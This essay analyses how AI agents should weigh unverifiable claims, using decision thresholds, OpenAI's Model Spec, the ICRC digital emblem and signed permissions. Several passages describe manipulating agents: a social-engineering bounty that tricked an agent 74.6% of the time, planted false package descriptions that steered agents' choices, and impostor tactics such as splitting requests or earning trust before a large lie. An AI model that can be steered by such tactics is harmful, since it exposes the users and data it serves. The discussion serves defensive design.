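OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, already listed assuming best intentions among the defaults for its models. In one example from that first Spec, a user who says he owns a small shop asks which shoplifting methods he should look out for, and the model tells him. A thief could have sent the same message. OpenAI said it would treat that as human misuse under its usage policies, and might take action against the user's account, rather than count the answer as a mistake by the model.

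By October 2025 the presumption was a root rule. OpenAI wanted its models to make three assumptions when a request is ambiguous:

- The user has goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person.
- The user means well.
- Unless there is evidence to the contrary, the user has a weak preference for kindness, truth, personal growth and the flourishing of humanity.

Instructions from higher levels override these assumptions, and the assumptions don't permit anything the Spec prohibits, such as instructions for building a bomb. Otherwise, the model should never refuse a request unless the chain of command requires it. For example, if a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should help without moralizing.

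The rule is about motives, so a model can assume that the locksmith means well without believing that she is a locksmith. It should assume the same about a user who gives no reason at all. On many questions, then, a user gains nothing by making a claim, which is what the security engineer wanted. The two positions lead to different answers when a request is acceptable from some people and not from others.

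OpenAI also lets its models give some weight to text from outside the conversation. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 revision clarified that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. For example, a coding agent might follow a project's notes on how to run its tests. Under the 2025 Spec, though, when the origin of an instruction is unclear, the model should ask the user before doing anything with serious consequences.

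The current Spec, from October 2026, has a new subsection called "consider context carefully". Newsroom America describes it as guidance on how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to judge what people intend. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralizing from it or letting it override the details of a request. He finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the presumption of good intent has probably survived, with more attention to the evidence for and against it.

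Two more rules apply to users who may be lying. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, which include honest mistakes as well as lies. The current Spec also has a root rule, quoted by Mowshowitz, that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if someone describes the task as a simulation. A user therefore can't make a model careless just by calling a company fictional. But the rule makes an exception for explicit instructions, and a user who lies about a simulation may be able to give those too.

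Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. One difficult case would be a locksmith whose story is plausible but slightly odd.

### How far the comparison with surrender holds

A rifleman has to respond to a surrender without knowing the man's name, and a radio operator has to respond to a distress call that may be only a voice. Defenders of good faith can point this out to anyone who objects that the rifleman can see who is surrendering, while a chatbot's user may be anyone with an email address. A user with a paid account leaves more of a record than a radio caller does, and the colleague who wrote about the dashboard used her own name. This reply fails for models that people download and run on their own computers, because no company keeps an account for those users.

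False claims to a chatbot are harder to punish. Lying to one about your job is not usually a crime, and a user who loses an account can often open another. In 2025 OpenAI told its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality. The company monitors for violations of its policies itself, and after human review it may report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. A burglar who posed as a locksmith to ask about a lock would probably never be contacted about it. Perfidy trials are also rare, and soldiers still surrender, but a soldier has a reason not to abuse the white flag because he may need it himself one day. The burglar has less reason to care whether models keep believing locksmiths. An employee falls between the two, since she could lose her job over a false claim and will need her colleagues to keep believing her.

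A soldier who surrenders also puts himself in danger, unlike the colleague or the locksmith. But a sailor who calls for help doesn't give up a weapon, and the master of a nearby ship still has to go to him. So a system can presume good faith without making senders vulnerable, although it then needs another way to discourage liars. Asking for details can sometimes do this. If the colleague has to name the person who approved the access, she puts a checkable statement on record, and a liar may prefer to drop the request.

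The most serious doubt is whether any convention covers claims typed to a chatbot. Armies train soldiers to recognize a surrender, and sailors learn what a distress call is for, but nobody teaches the public that false claims to a model make true ones harder to trust. Some users tell a model false things for fun, as part of a story, or to see what it will do, and researchers do so to test it.

One reason to presume good faith is that the convention of doing so is much older than chatbots. In *Languages and Language* (1975), the philosopher David Lewis argued that a population speaks a language because its members share a convention of truthfulness and trust in it. Speakers try to say only what is true in that language, and hearers tend to believe them, each because the others do the same. On this account, anyone who writes to a model in plain English is relying on a convention against lying.

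People may not feel bound by ordinary honesty when they deal with a machine. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Alain Cohn, Tobias Gesche and Michel André Maréchal (2022) ran two experiments with 866 people who could earn money by misreporting results. Participants cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a human, and giving the machine human features made no difference. In the second experiment, dishonest people preferred the machine when they had a chance to cheat. These were small lies for money, told to machines much simpler than current models, but the results count against assuming that people will be as honest with models as they are with each other.

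A defender can also reply that presuming good faith could help start a convention. If models usually accepted people's claims, and companies punished the liars they caught, users might come to see honest claims as worth protecting. On Mavrodes's account, nobody would yet have a convention-based duty to honor such claims, though a developer might have good reason to help create the convention. Whether distrust weakens an existing convention is a separate, empirical question.

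Even when the liar is to blame, someone else may bear the loss. Under the criminal law doctrine of the innocent agent, if a nurse gives a patient poison that someone has told her is medicine, the poisoner is guilty of the killing and the nurse is not, provided she had no reason to suspect him. But a bank that pays out on a customer's forged signature generally can't take the money from the customer's account, even if the forgery was excellent and the clerk was careful. The bank bears the loss unless it can find the forger. A company whose agent gives the wrong contractor access to someone else's data is more like the bank than the nurse.

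## The case for weighing a claim by what it would unlock

A bank that bears the loss from forged signatures has reason to look harder at a withdrawal of $50,000 than at one of $50. Similarly, people who take a middle position on unchecked claims want agents to decide how much trust a claim needs by what the sender would get from it, rather than ignore a stranger's word or presume it is true.

### A threshold for honoring a claim

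Suppose an agent has to honor or refuse a claim on the spot, and the claim is true with probability p. Refusing a true claim causes a loss B, such as a customer being locked out of her own home. Honoring a false claim causes a loss L, such as a burglary. The other two outcomes cause no loss.

An agent that honors the claim is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. An agent that refuses has an expected loss of p × B. Honoring is better when

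(1 − p) × L < p × B, which rearranges to p > L / (L + B).

The odds that the claim is true must be greater than L/B. If believing a liar would do twenty times as much harm as refusing an honest person, the agent needs odds better than 20 to 1. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so a court should convict only if it is more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure of guilt.

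Honest mistakes lower p just as lies do, since p is the chance that the claim is true, not that the sender is sincere. The agent also has to work out L as if the claim were false. If a burglar writes that the lock is on a practice board in his garage, where opening it would hurt nobody, an agent that bases L on his story will set it at zero.

The two losses often fall on different people. If the wrong contractor gets into the dashboard, the harm may fall on the customers whose data it shows, who were never asked to accept the risk. A company that thinks this is worse than inconveniencing a colleague can count L double. If B = 1 and L = 2, doubling L would raise the threshold from 0.67 to 0.80.

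Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but precision matters only in close cases. If L is a million times B, as it might be for help with a nerve agent, the threshold is 0.999999, and no story a stranger types will reach it.

### One claim, two answers

In the example of the thousand people, giving a good reason slightly lowered the odds that a person was honest. A claim that takes no effort to make can lower them further. Suppose 90 of every 100 senders are honest, and half of the honest senders make a certain claim, as do 90% of the impostors. Then 45 honest senders and nine impostors make the claim. The odds that someone who makes it is honest are 5 to 1, down from 9 to 1 before the claim, and p falls from 0.90 to about 0.83.

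Let B be 1, and suppose the agent trusts the sender equally in two cases. If the claim would unlock something with L = 2, the threshold is 0.67 and the agent should honor the claim. If L is 20 instead, the threshold rises to 0.95 and the agent should refuse.

The senders who kept quiet include 45 honest people and one impostor, so their odds of being honest are 45 to 1, good enough even for L = 20. An agent that followed the arithmetic would, oddly, help people who gave no reason and refuse people who gave one. Impostors would soon notice and keep quiet too. They do best by giving reasons exactly as often as honest people do, which returns everyone's odds to 9 to 1. The claim then carries no information, as the security engineer said, and the agent decides by the stakes alone.

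A claim that is awkward for an impostor to make can still raise trust. Suppose half of the honest senders, but only 5% of the impostors, would name an approver whom the agent could call. The odds that a sender who names one is honest are then 90 to 1, which is enough for L = 20 even if the agent never calls. This works only while impostors believe the agent might call.

### When a check is worth its cost

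Now let the agent check the claim first. The check costs c, which includes the owner's time and the honest sender's wait, and it is never wrong. The agent pays c whether the claim is true or false and then makes no mistake. So checking is the best choice when c is less than both (1 − p) × L, the expected loss from honoring, and p × B, the expected loss from refusing. For the claim with p of about 0.83 and B = 1:

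| | L = 2 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for honoring | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Expected loss from honoring | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| Expected loss from refusing | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Best choice without a check | Honor | Refuse |
| Check if c is below | 0.33 | 0.83 |

The agent should give up more to get a check when L is 20, but even if L were 200, a check would be worth no more than 0.83. The agent can always refuse, and the loss from refusing is 0.83 however bad a false acceptance would be.

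Real checks miss some impostors. If a check catches nine in ten, the expected loss from the rest is 0.33 when L = 20, so checking is better than refusing only if running the check subtracts less than 0.50 from the agent's expected payoff. When L = 200, the expected loss is 3.33, and the agent should refuse even if running the check subtracts nothing.

This fits the bill-paying agent in OpenAI's current Spec, which asks its user before paying into changed bank details. Answering takes the user a minute, and money sent to a fraudster is hard to get back. It also fits the dashboard case, because the dashboard has an owner to ask. The locksmith usually still has to choose between honoring the claim and refusing it.

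### Requests to stop and requests to act

Suppose an agent is deleting a company's old files when a stranger emails to say that the files are evidence in a lawsuit and the agent must stop. If the agent stops and the stranger is wrong, the company loses a day, which we can count as L = 1. If the agent carries on and the stranger is right, the company destroys evidence, which we can count as B = 50. The agent should therefore stop if there is more than about a 2% chance that the stranger is right.

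If the same stranger writes that the lawsuit is over and the agent may delete the files it was keeping, the two losses are swapped. Wrongly believing him now means a loss of 50 and wrongly doubting him a loss of 1, so the agent needs to be more than 98% sure before deleting them.

A request for restraint usually needs less proof than a request to act, because an agent that pauses by mistake can start again, while one that wrongly deletes, pays or publishes something often can't undo it. Impostors also have less to gain from a pause than from a payment.

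OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also favored stopping or inaction in several places. When two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. Every long task needs a shutdown timer, and when it runs out, the agent must stop until someone confirms a new scope (the agreed limits of the job). If the agent delegates work, its sub-agents must respect stop-work requests too. OpenAI also wanted agents to prepare for sudden interruptions by backing up their work, doing dry runs and recording how to reverse what they had done. These rules concern stops that come from the agent's principals, but an agent that has prepared this way also loses little when a stranger halts it for no reason.

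The pattern fails when stopping is itself dangerous. A criminal who is about to encrypt a company's files would want the company's backup agent to believe that the storage team needs tonight's backup paused. A request that a security agent stop blocking a login is a request for access. The agent has to consider what will happen during the pause, however the request is worded.

Someone who sends a false stop every hour can also block needed work indefinitely, although each pause seems minor. A company can limit the damage by letting a stranger's stop lapse after an hour unless a principal confirms it, and by ignoring repeats from the same sender.

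Honoring a white flag also calls for restraint, but holding fire exposes the captor to danger. If he counts the surrendering man's life as equal to his own, L and B are equal and the threshold is 0.50. If a trick would kill him and two comrades, the threshold is 0.75. Under the law, he isn't meant to repeat this calculation for each surrender, but legal rules do change the quantities in it. Requiring a clear act of surrender raises p, and the captor's right to order the man forward lowers L. B may also be larger than one life, if shooting men who surrender leads others to fight on.

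### Making a mistake cheaper

An agent that can't raise p can often lower L. In one of OpenAI's examples from 2025, a user asks the model to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete six months of promotional email. The model offers to show her the list before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotional email so she can recover it. OpenAI also preferred steps the agent can undo itself to steps the user would have to undo.

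The same tactic works on claims. Suppose an agent doubts a request to delete a shared folder, with L = 20 and p still about 0.83. If moving the folder to an archive instead cuts L to 2, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.67, and the agent can archive the folder without further proof from the sender.

Information is harder to take back, so a model has to rely on partial help with the locksmith. It could explain how her type of lock works and how to tell a worn cylinder from a broken one, but leave out how to bypass it and suggest that she ask the manufacturer. Suppose an impostor could then do harm of 2 instead of 20, and an honest locksmith would lose 0.3 instead of 1. The expected loss is 0.33 + 0.25, or 0.58, which is lower than for refusing (0.83) or answering in full (3.33). Partial help works poorly when the same information is both useful and dangerous, as may well be the case with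 locks.

For the dashboard, partial help might be access that expires tonight, or a copy without customers' names. Either would still give a contractor who only needs last month's totals everything they need.

In the formula, asking a principal to confirm is the check, and c includes the principal's patience. OpenAI kept c down by settling a scope at the start, covering what the agent may pursue, what money, time, data or access it may use, and when it must pause. In one example, a user wants an agent to book a business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the agent restates the dates, flights and hotel, proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks whether this is right. That one question covers a dozen purchases, and the budget limits what the agent can lose if a hotel's website deceives it.

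Only the original user or developer could widen the scope. An agent that saw a better way outside it had to ask, even if the extra step was plainly in the user's interest. It seems better to use the threshold rule for choices within a scope and leave the boundary to the user or developer. Taken literally, the rule would also let a claim with a 99% chance of being true unlock a harmless step outside the scope. But an agent that widens its own permissions whenever it feels 99% sure is safe only if its estimates are accurate, and a deceiver tries to distort those estimates.

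OpenAI also told its models to lean toward asking before a high-stakes step when an instruction doesn't fit what the user seems to want, or when the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not". The current Spec keeps this approach. According to KIberblick, in unclear, sensitive or high-stakes cases a model should ask a question or state the assumption it is making, which takes less of the user's attention. Mowshowitz adds that the model may offer a safer alternative.

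Asking for confirmation helps verify a claim only if the person who confirms it is not the one who made it. When a web page contains a suspicious instruction, the user can say whether she wants it carried out. But when the user herself claims to be a locksmith, asking whether she is sure provides almost no further evidence.

### Impostors follow the rewards

A critic from the strict side will say that p doesn't hold still. Once an agent honors a claim, more impostors will make it.

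In the earlier example, 45 honest people and nine impostors made the claim. With L = 2 and B = 1, honoring it is worthwhile as long as honest claimants outnumber impostors by more than 2 to 1, so the agent can tolerate up to 22 impostors. If word spreads and 40 impostors make the claim, the odds fall to about 1.1 to 1, and the agent should refuse all 85 people.

Defenders of the rule reply that impostors seek large rewards, and the agent honors weak claims only where the reward is small. A developer can also base the policy on the value p would have after impostors had adapted, rather than its value on the first day.

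That is good advice but hard to follow, because a developer rarely finds out which self-described locksmiths were burglars. As a result, p can fall for a long time before anyone notices. It may fall further if honest people stop using a signal that no longer helps them.

### Small grants that add up

An impostor whose request with L = 20 would be refused may split it into ten requests, each with L = 2. At odds of 5 to 1, the agent honors every one. Its total expected loss is 3.3, the same as for the single request it would have refused. If the sender is an impostor, the agent is wrong all ten times, so the errors don't average out.

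Whether the agent has made a mistake depends on B. If an honest sender needs every piece and loses 1 each time the agent refuses, the loss from refusing all ten would be 8.3, and the agent was right to help. If the ten pieces together are worth only 1 to her, the agent has counted the same benefit ten times. The pieces may also do more harm together than apart. Ten exports that each look harmless might combine into a list of customers with their home addresses.

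The obvious fix is for the agent to keep a running total and judge each request together with everything the sender has already received. OpenAI's scopes did this for money, since the maximum cost covered the whole job and any sub-agents had to work under the same scope. An impostor with ten accounts can get around a total kept for each sender, so a company can limit the data instead, releasing no more than, say, fifty customer records a day in total to people without the owner's approval. Honest people with large jobs will find this annoying, but they are also the most likely to know whom to ask for an exception.

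### A patient enemy

A sender can earn trust with ten true claims and then lie when the eleventh matters more. *A Theory of Credibility*, by the economist Joel Sobel (1985), models how someone decides whether to trust another party whose motives are uncertain. That party can show reliability only through actions, so he becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. A friend has every reason to do this, and so does an enemy for a time. Each time the enemy speaks, he can lie and lose his credibility, or tell the truth and keep it for later. He tells the truth while little is at stake, and lies when the stakes are high enough that a better chance is unlikely to come.

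An enemy can easily win a naive agent's trust by telling the truth about small things. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a sender is honest, and the sender makes ten small claims that all prove true. If the agent assumes that an enemy would lie one time in ten, it calculates that an enemy had only a 35% chance of making ten true claims, and its odds rise to about 26 to 1. It will now honor a claim with L = 20. But an enemy who was waiting to make that claim would have told the truth all ten times. If every enemy is that patient, the record is no evidence of honesty, so the odds are still 9 to 1 and the agent should refuse.

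*The Confidence Game*, a 2026 paper on people who delegate decisions to AI, helps explain why track records mislead. In the paper, the sender has two hidden traits, honesty and ability. Ten accurate claims show that a sender knows the facts, but they don't establish honesty, because a well-informed enemy knows the facts too.

According to the CIA's *Observations on Double Agent*, Soviet intelligence services would give up valuable true information through an important double agent to convince the other side that he was genuine. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod treated double agents, cracked codes and new weapons as one problem. Using any of them risks revealing it, so a government has to decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important. A rival that has caused no trouble over small matters may therefore be saving its most valuable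 deception for a larger one.

In earlier models of advisers and their clients, as Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarize them, exploiting trust usually destroys it for good, so an enemy can exploit it once for a large gain. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a sender who exploits trust repeatedly. He tells the truth until trust reaches an upper level, deceives until it falls below a lower one, and then starts rebuilding it. If the levels were 0.8 and 0.4, a trust score of 0.6 could belong to a sender who is building trust or to one who is exploiting it. To tell which, the receiver would have to know whether the score had been rising or falling.

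One reply is to raise the stakes gradually. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyzes a repeated game in which an adviser sends messages that are free to send and impossible to verify. The adviser doesn't know whether the receiver shares his aims, whereas an agent weighing a claim is the receiver and doesn't know the sender's motives. When the possible conflict is large and the receiver's reputation is poor, both do best if the stakes start small and increase. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow, at a rate that leaves a biased receiver indifferent between behaving well and exploiting the adviser. Some biased receivers therefore reveal themselves early, while the stakes are low, and good behavior from the rest becomes evidence that they share the adviser's aims.

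By contrast, a jump from L = 2 to L = 20 gives every enemy a reason to wait. But gradual increases don't remove the danger, because in the last round the stakes are highest and a biased person has no reputation left to protect. An agent also rarely knows which request will be the last.

Another reply is to ignore the claimant's track record once the stakes are high. Even for the naive agent, at odds of 26 to 1, a perfect check before honoring a claim with L = 20 is worth up to about 0.75. A colleague who has been right for ten years will resent waiting for the dashboard owner's reply, but an enemy with the same record can't get past an owner who never gave permission.

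## The case for making signals checkable and punishing forgery

Asking the dashboard's owner works even against a patient enemy, but she may take a day to answer. If the request came with her permission in a form nobody else could produce, the agent could check it in a fraction of a second. In the earlier formula, c would fall almost to zero, so checking would be worthwhile even when little was at stake.

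Supporters of checkable signals want people to face the choice between trust and suspicion less often. They accept that some claims will always be uncheckable, but they would rather reduce the number of such claims than perfect the response to them. They also want people who forge the new signals to face a real penalty.

### A red cross for computers

In 2022 the ICRC made headlines after hackers broke into servers holding its data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people, according to Geneva Solutions' *ICRC launches a digital emblem*. A hospital can paint a red cross on its roof, but it has no equivalent marking for its servers. Since 2020 the ICRC has worked with research institutions on a digital emblem, a piece of data that marks a computer system as protected under the law of war, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*.

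The emblem doesn't block attacks, so it works only if attackers look for it and choose to respect it. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) quotes an ICRC scenario in which one state's malware is spreading through the computers that manage its enemy's military supplies. The attackers find emblems on some of the machines, learn that those machines belong to a hospital, and change the malware to spare them.

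According to Fainchtein (2026), in *DIEM Use Cases and Requirements*, an attacker will check for a digital emblem only if he is confident that his target can't fake it and that checking won't warn the target. If a hospital could see who had looked up its emblem, the lookups would warn it of coming attacks, and an army might put emblems on its own machines to get the same warning. A soldier can look at a red cross through binoculars without anyone in the hospital noticing. D'Cunha and Vignati (2026), in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, want the digital version to allow the same, which they call covert inspection.

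The ICRC also doesn't want a central office to control who uses the emblem. States and other parties to a conflict would authorize their own hospitals, as they do now. A hospital must be able to remove its emblem without leaving a trace, because an attacker who ignores the law could use emblems to find targets.

The ICRC settled on a design called ADEM, short for Authentic Digital Emblem. As Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, describes it, the system works roughly like this:

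1. A hospital writes a short statement that lists its protected internet addresses and an expiry date. It signs the statement with a secret key. Anyone can confirm the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.
2. An authority, such as the hospital's government, signs an endorsement saying that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may use the emblem. The endorsement can limit which addresses the hospital may mark and for how long.
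3. The hospital publishes both documents, for example in the domain name system (DNS), the public directory that computers use to find internet addresses.
4. An attacker looks up the documents and checks the signatures on his own computer, using a public key he already trusts, perhaps that of an allied government.

Computers look things up in the DNS constantly, often through a provider that serves millions of people, so a hospital can't easily tell who is looking up its emblem. Fainchtein would accept hiding checks among other lookups in this way, provided each design states who could detect a check and when. But many people other than attackers have to look up emblems too, or a lookup will warn the hospital that an attacker may be checking it.

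A signature also can't show that the machine behind an address really belongs to a hospital. Liskij and colleagues describe two ways a dishonest administrator could cheat while the signature remained valid. He could give a military computer the address named in a hospital's emblem, or route the military computer's traffic through a hospital machine.

Their remedy is tamper-resistant hardware in each protected machine, which adds a proof to every encrypted connection the machine opens. An attacker who has secretly installed a program on the machine can have it connect to his own server, then use the proof to check whether the program and the hardware are on the same machine. In a prototype, generating the proof took about 144 milliseconds per connection. Because the attacker has to break in before he can check, this protects a hospital from damage but not from intrusion. Researchers have extracted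 secret keys from such hardware, and anyone who did so could copy the emblem.

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) raises another problem with emblems that drones can read. A drone might spare a marked target without its operators finding out, so nobody would investigate whether the mark was genuine. An army that can't discover misuse has little reason to program its drones to respect the emblem.

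### How far the emblem has got

In July 2026 the ICRC announced that the emblem was entering an "operational phase". ICTjournal's *Le CICR teste son emblème destiné à signaler les infrastructures numériques* (2026) calls it a phase of tests and standardization, a description that fits the technical documents better.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on digital emblems that began work in July 2025. Its charter calls for a list of requirements, then an architecture, then a protocol for finding and checking emblems through the DNS. The group had planned a last call for comments on the requirements in November 2025, but it was still revising them in July 2026. The requirements were the only document it had adopted, according to IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*. The ADEM specification was one person's draft.

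The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has also started work on standards for the emblem. Once the technical standards are final, the ICRC intends to ask states how to write the emblem into the law of war, perhaps by amending an existing treaty. *The Digital Emblem* (ICRC, 2026) reports that the ICRC was still promoting the project in November 2026, when the organizers of an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, selected it as an outstanding case.

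### A permission an agent can check

Companies can move faster than treaty negotiators because a company controls its agents and the systems they use. The dashboard's owner could sign a statement that the agent may give this contractor read access to this dashboard, once, before Friday. The agent would check her signature before adding him or, better still, the dashboard software would.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, explain why the statement has to be so specific. Even proof that someone has delegated a general power to an agent doesn't show that it may do a particular thing. They would tie each permission to one agent, one request, one context and one version of the company's policy, and add a one-time number and a time limit. Each of these details prevents a different misuse:

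- If the permission doesn't name the agent, another agent can copy it and use it.
- If it doesn't name the dashboard, the same agent can use it to open a different one.
- If it leaves out the context, a permission meant for a test system might work on the live one.
- Without the one-time number and the time limit, someone could use it again after the contractor has left.

They also use a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the facts behind it. A supplier could prove that its contractor meets the policy without handing over his personnel file. Their prototype doesn't yet tie the permission to its context, and they leave open how to ensure that the action an agent carries out is the one that was approved.

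One way to narrow that gap is to check as late as possible. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes software that intercepts each tool call an agent tries to make. The agent has a signed "passport" that lists what it may do and sets limits, such as $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a day. The software compares the action with the passport and the company's policy, using fixed rules and no AI model. If it can't reach the policy, it blocks the action. In a benchmark, the median decision took 53 milliseconds.

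Uchibeke also offered a $5,000 bounty to people who could trick an agent. Under a permissive policy, social engineering succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive one, a comparable group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts. Uchibeke works for the company behind the system. The result also doesn't show how many honest requests would get through, since a policy that forbids nearly everything would also stop these attacks. A swindler who asks for $4,900 may still succeed, because the check doesn't catch a bad payment that is within the limits.

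### Taking a permission back

Permissions have to end when someone leaves or a key is stolen. An expiry date is a crude way to do this, but it limits the harm, since a permission that lasts an hour can be misused for at most an hour. The alternative is revocation, in which the issuer cancels a permission and the cancellation has to reach every system that relies on it.

Checking permissions becomes difficult once people pass them on. Suppose a company lets a manager export data, and she passes that right to her agent. The company may also have given the agent the right directly. A list of current permissions looks the same either way, because the agent can export data in both cases. But when the manager leaves and the company withdraws her right, the agent should keep access only if the company also granted it directly.

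Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *ResidualAuth* that the number of such hidden differences can grow with the square of the number of people and agents involved. With ten people and agents below the company's owner, a system may need 45 yes-or-no facts in addition to knowing who can currently reach whom. A database can easily store these facts, but a model working from a summary may not have them.

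The researchers gave four models 16 pairs of cases like these and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both cases right. With a short extract of the events, each model got between zero and two pairs right. With a trusted allow-or-deny decision on the request added, each got 15 or 16. The low scores partly reflect how much a short extract can leave out. Even so, it seems safer for a company to keep the full record outside the model and let ordinary software decide whether to allow a request.

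### Claims that carry their own status

Even without a signature, a system can record what anyone has checked about a claim. For the dashboard message, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sender | A colleague, confirmed by company login |
| Claim | The contractor's access "is authorized" |
| Who gave permission | Not stated |
| Evidence of permission | None |
| Next step | Owner asked at 10:14, no reply yet |

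An agent that reads this record is less likely to treat a permission as confirmed when only the sender has been. Models can drop a claim's status when they pass the claim on, so the record should be stored where they can't rewrite it.

Similarly, ADEM's check can return eight results, from "unsigned" to "endorsed" by a party whose key the checker already trusts. This is more useful than a score alone, especially between companies. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that an agent receiving another company's confidence score can't tell what evidence it is based on. They fear that engineers will treat the score as fact anyway. Sending the evidence with the score might solve this, but could expose a customer's private conversations.

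A label may also have no effect if the model is free to ignore it. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested agents that choose between two software packages. One publisher's description falsely said that the rival package was no longer maintained. The agent chose that publisher's package in all 72 cases, and did so again when the researchers presented each description as its publisher's own words. Adding a valid digital signature reduced this only to 69. The signature proved only who had published the package, yet in half the replies the model cited it as a reason to believe the claim.

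Louck and colleagues had more success with a rule about who may say what. A publisher has "standing" to describe its own package but not to declare a rival's package dead. Software can check who owns a package without determining whether the claim is true. Using this rule to decide which descriptions needed intervention stopped 130 of 131 otherwise successful attacks and disturbed none of 348 honest choices. In the dashboard case, the colleague can speak for herself, but only the owner has standing to say that the owner agreed.

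### Wider access for verified professionals

Similarly, if the locksmith proved her trade once, a model could give her fuller answers from then on. OpenAI and Anthropic have built programs like this for people whose work resembles an attacker's.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity online, and companies can apply on behalf of teams. Verified users face fewer obstacles in defensive work such as finding software flaws, but OpenAI still forbids them to steal data or deploy malware. In April it began expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the most thoroughly vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work. OpenAI has worked through institutions in biology. Also in April, it opened GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, to qualified organizations.

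Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7, a model whose filters block high-risk security requests. Through the program, professionals such as penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, can apply for wider access. Anthropic limited a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations that defend important software. Its 2025 report on its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards described exempting vetted customers from some biology filters.

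These programs check a person or an organization but usually not each request. A verified penetration tester may ask about a network whose owner never hired her. Still, the company knows whom it has verified, and someone who loses access for lying can't regain it just by using a new email address.

### Forged requests from the police

American law allows an internet company to hand over customer data without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Police ask for data under this rule by sending emergency data requests, for example when a child is missing. A company that waits for proof may be too late, so most of these requests used to succeed. In the second half of 2020, Apple provided data in response to 93% of the emergency requests it received.

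Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses to hackers who sent forged police requests in 2021. The security journalist Brian Krebs explained that month how hackers broke into a police department's email system and sent the request from a real officer's account. Discord, a messaging company, also handed over data. It said it had confirmed that the police account was genuine, and learned only later that someone else was using it.

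The companies had trusted the channel because few outsiders could write to it, but it was only as secure as the weakest police email system in the world. Some companies now accept requests through a portal run by the firm Kodex, where officers must first register and pass checks. Kodex's founder told Krebs in 2024 that about 30% of the emergency requests the firm had handled in a year (485 of 1,597) failed a second round of checks. Some of those may have come from real officers who filled in a form badly.

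A company can also telephone the officer's supervisor, using a number from its own records rather than one from the email. The call takes a few minutes, which is a long time in a kidnapping but much less than getting a court order takes. Companies could therefore help find missing children without believing every request.

### What a credential leaves out

A critic who presumes good faith would say that proving who someone is doesn't prove what they intend. Bhatia and Neuman make a related point about agents that shop on people's behalf. In 2026, Mastercard and Google released Verifiable Intent, a standard that ties a purchase to limits the buyer has approved, such as the amount, the merchant and the time. Bhatia and Neuman find the engineering sound but the name misleading, because software can confirm that a purchase stayed under $200 but not that it was what the buyer wanted. They would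 report whether a purchase met the limits separately from how well it matched the buyer's wishes, and would give the second as an estimate.

Defenders of credentials can accept that a credential doesn't settle everything and still argue that it's useful. A verified locksmith is probably less likely to be a burglar than a stranger who only claims to be a locksmith. For dangerous requests, a company can verify the person and also monitor what they ask.

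Thieves can steal credentials, as they did with the police email accounts. Short expiry dates, revocation, and tying each permission to one request all limit the damage. For example, a thief who steals the dashboard owner's signed note can let in only one contractor, rather than anyone, as would be possible with her password.

A strict check can also hurt the person it protects. In an example from Bhatia and Neuman, a customer's agent pays a deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands her full bank history and biometric identification, which she never agreed to share. Security software correctly stops the process, and she loses her deposit. A person could have argued with the agency or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman want each permission to specify what should happen if the job stops halfway, but they suspect that if recovery becomes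 too easy, developers will put less effort into getting the first check right.

The most troubling objection is that credentials can hurt honest people who don't have them. Suppose 90 of every 100 people who make a claim are honest. With L = 2 and B = 1, an agent should honor a claim that is more than 67% likely to be true, so it helps all 100. Now 80 of the honest people get a credential that no impostor can obtain. The agent can safely help those 80, even with much riskier requests. But the other 20 are ten honest people and ten impostors, so an uncredentialed claim is only 50% likely to be true. The agent should now refuse all 20, including the ten honest people, who have done nothing differently.

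They might include the tenant who lost her keys, a security researcher with no employer, or a hospital in a country whose government has collapsed. Designers can make allowances for them. ADEM lets a hospital that can't set up the full system sign an emblem with a key alone, though Linker strongly advises checkers not to accept such an emblem until they have confirmed the key some other way. A company could accept several kinds of proof, such as a reference from a verified colleague. It could also keep giving everyone the answers they got before the credential existed, and use the credential only to unlock more. In the example, that means still helping ten impostors in order to help ten honest people.

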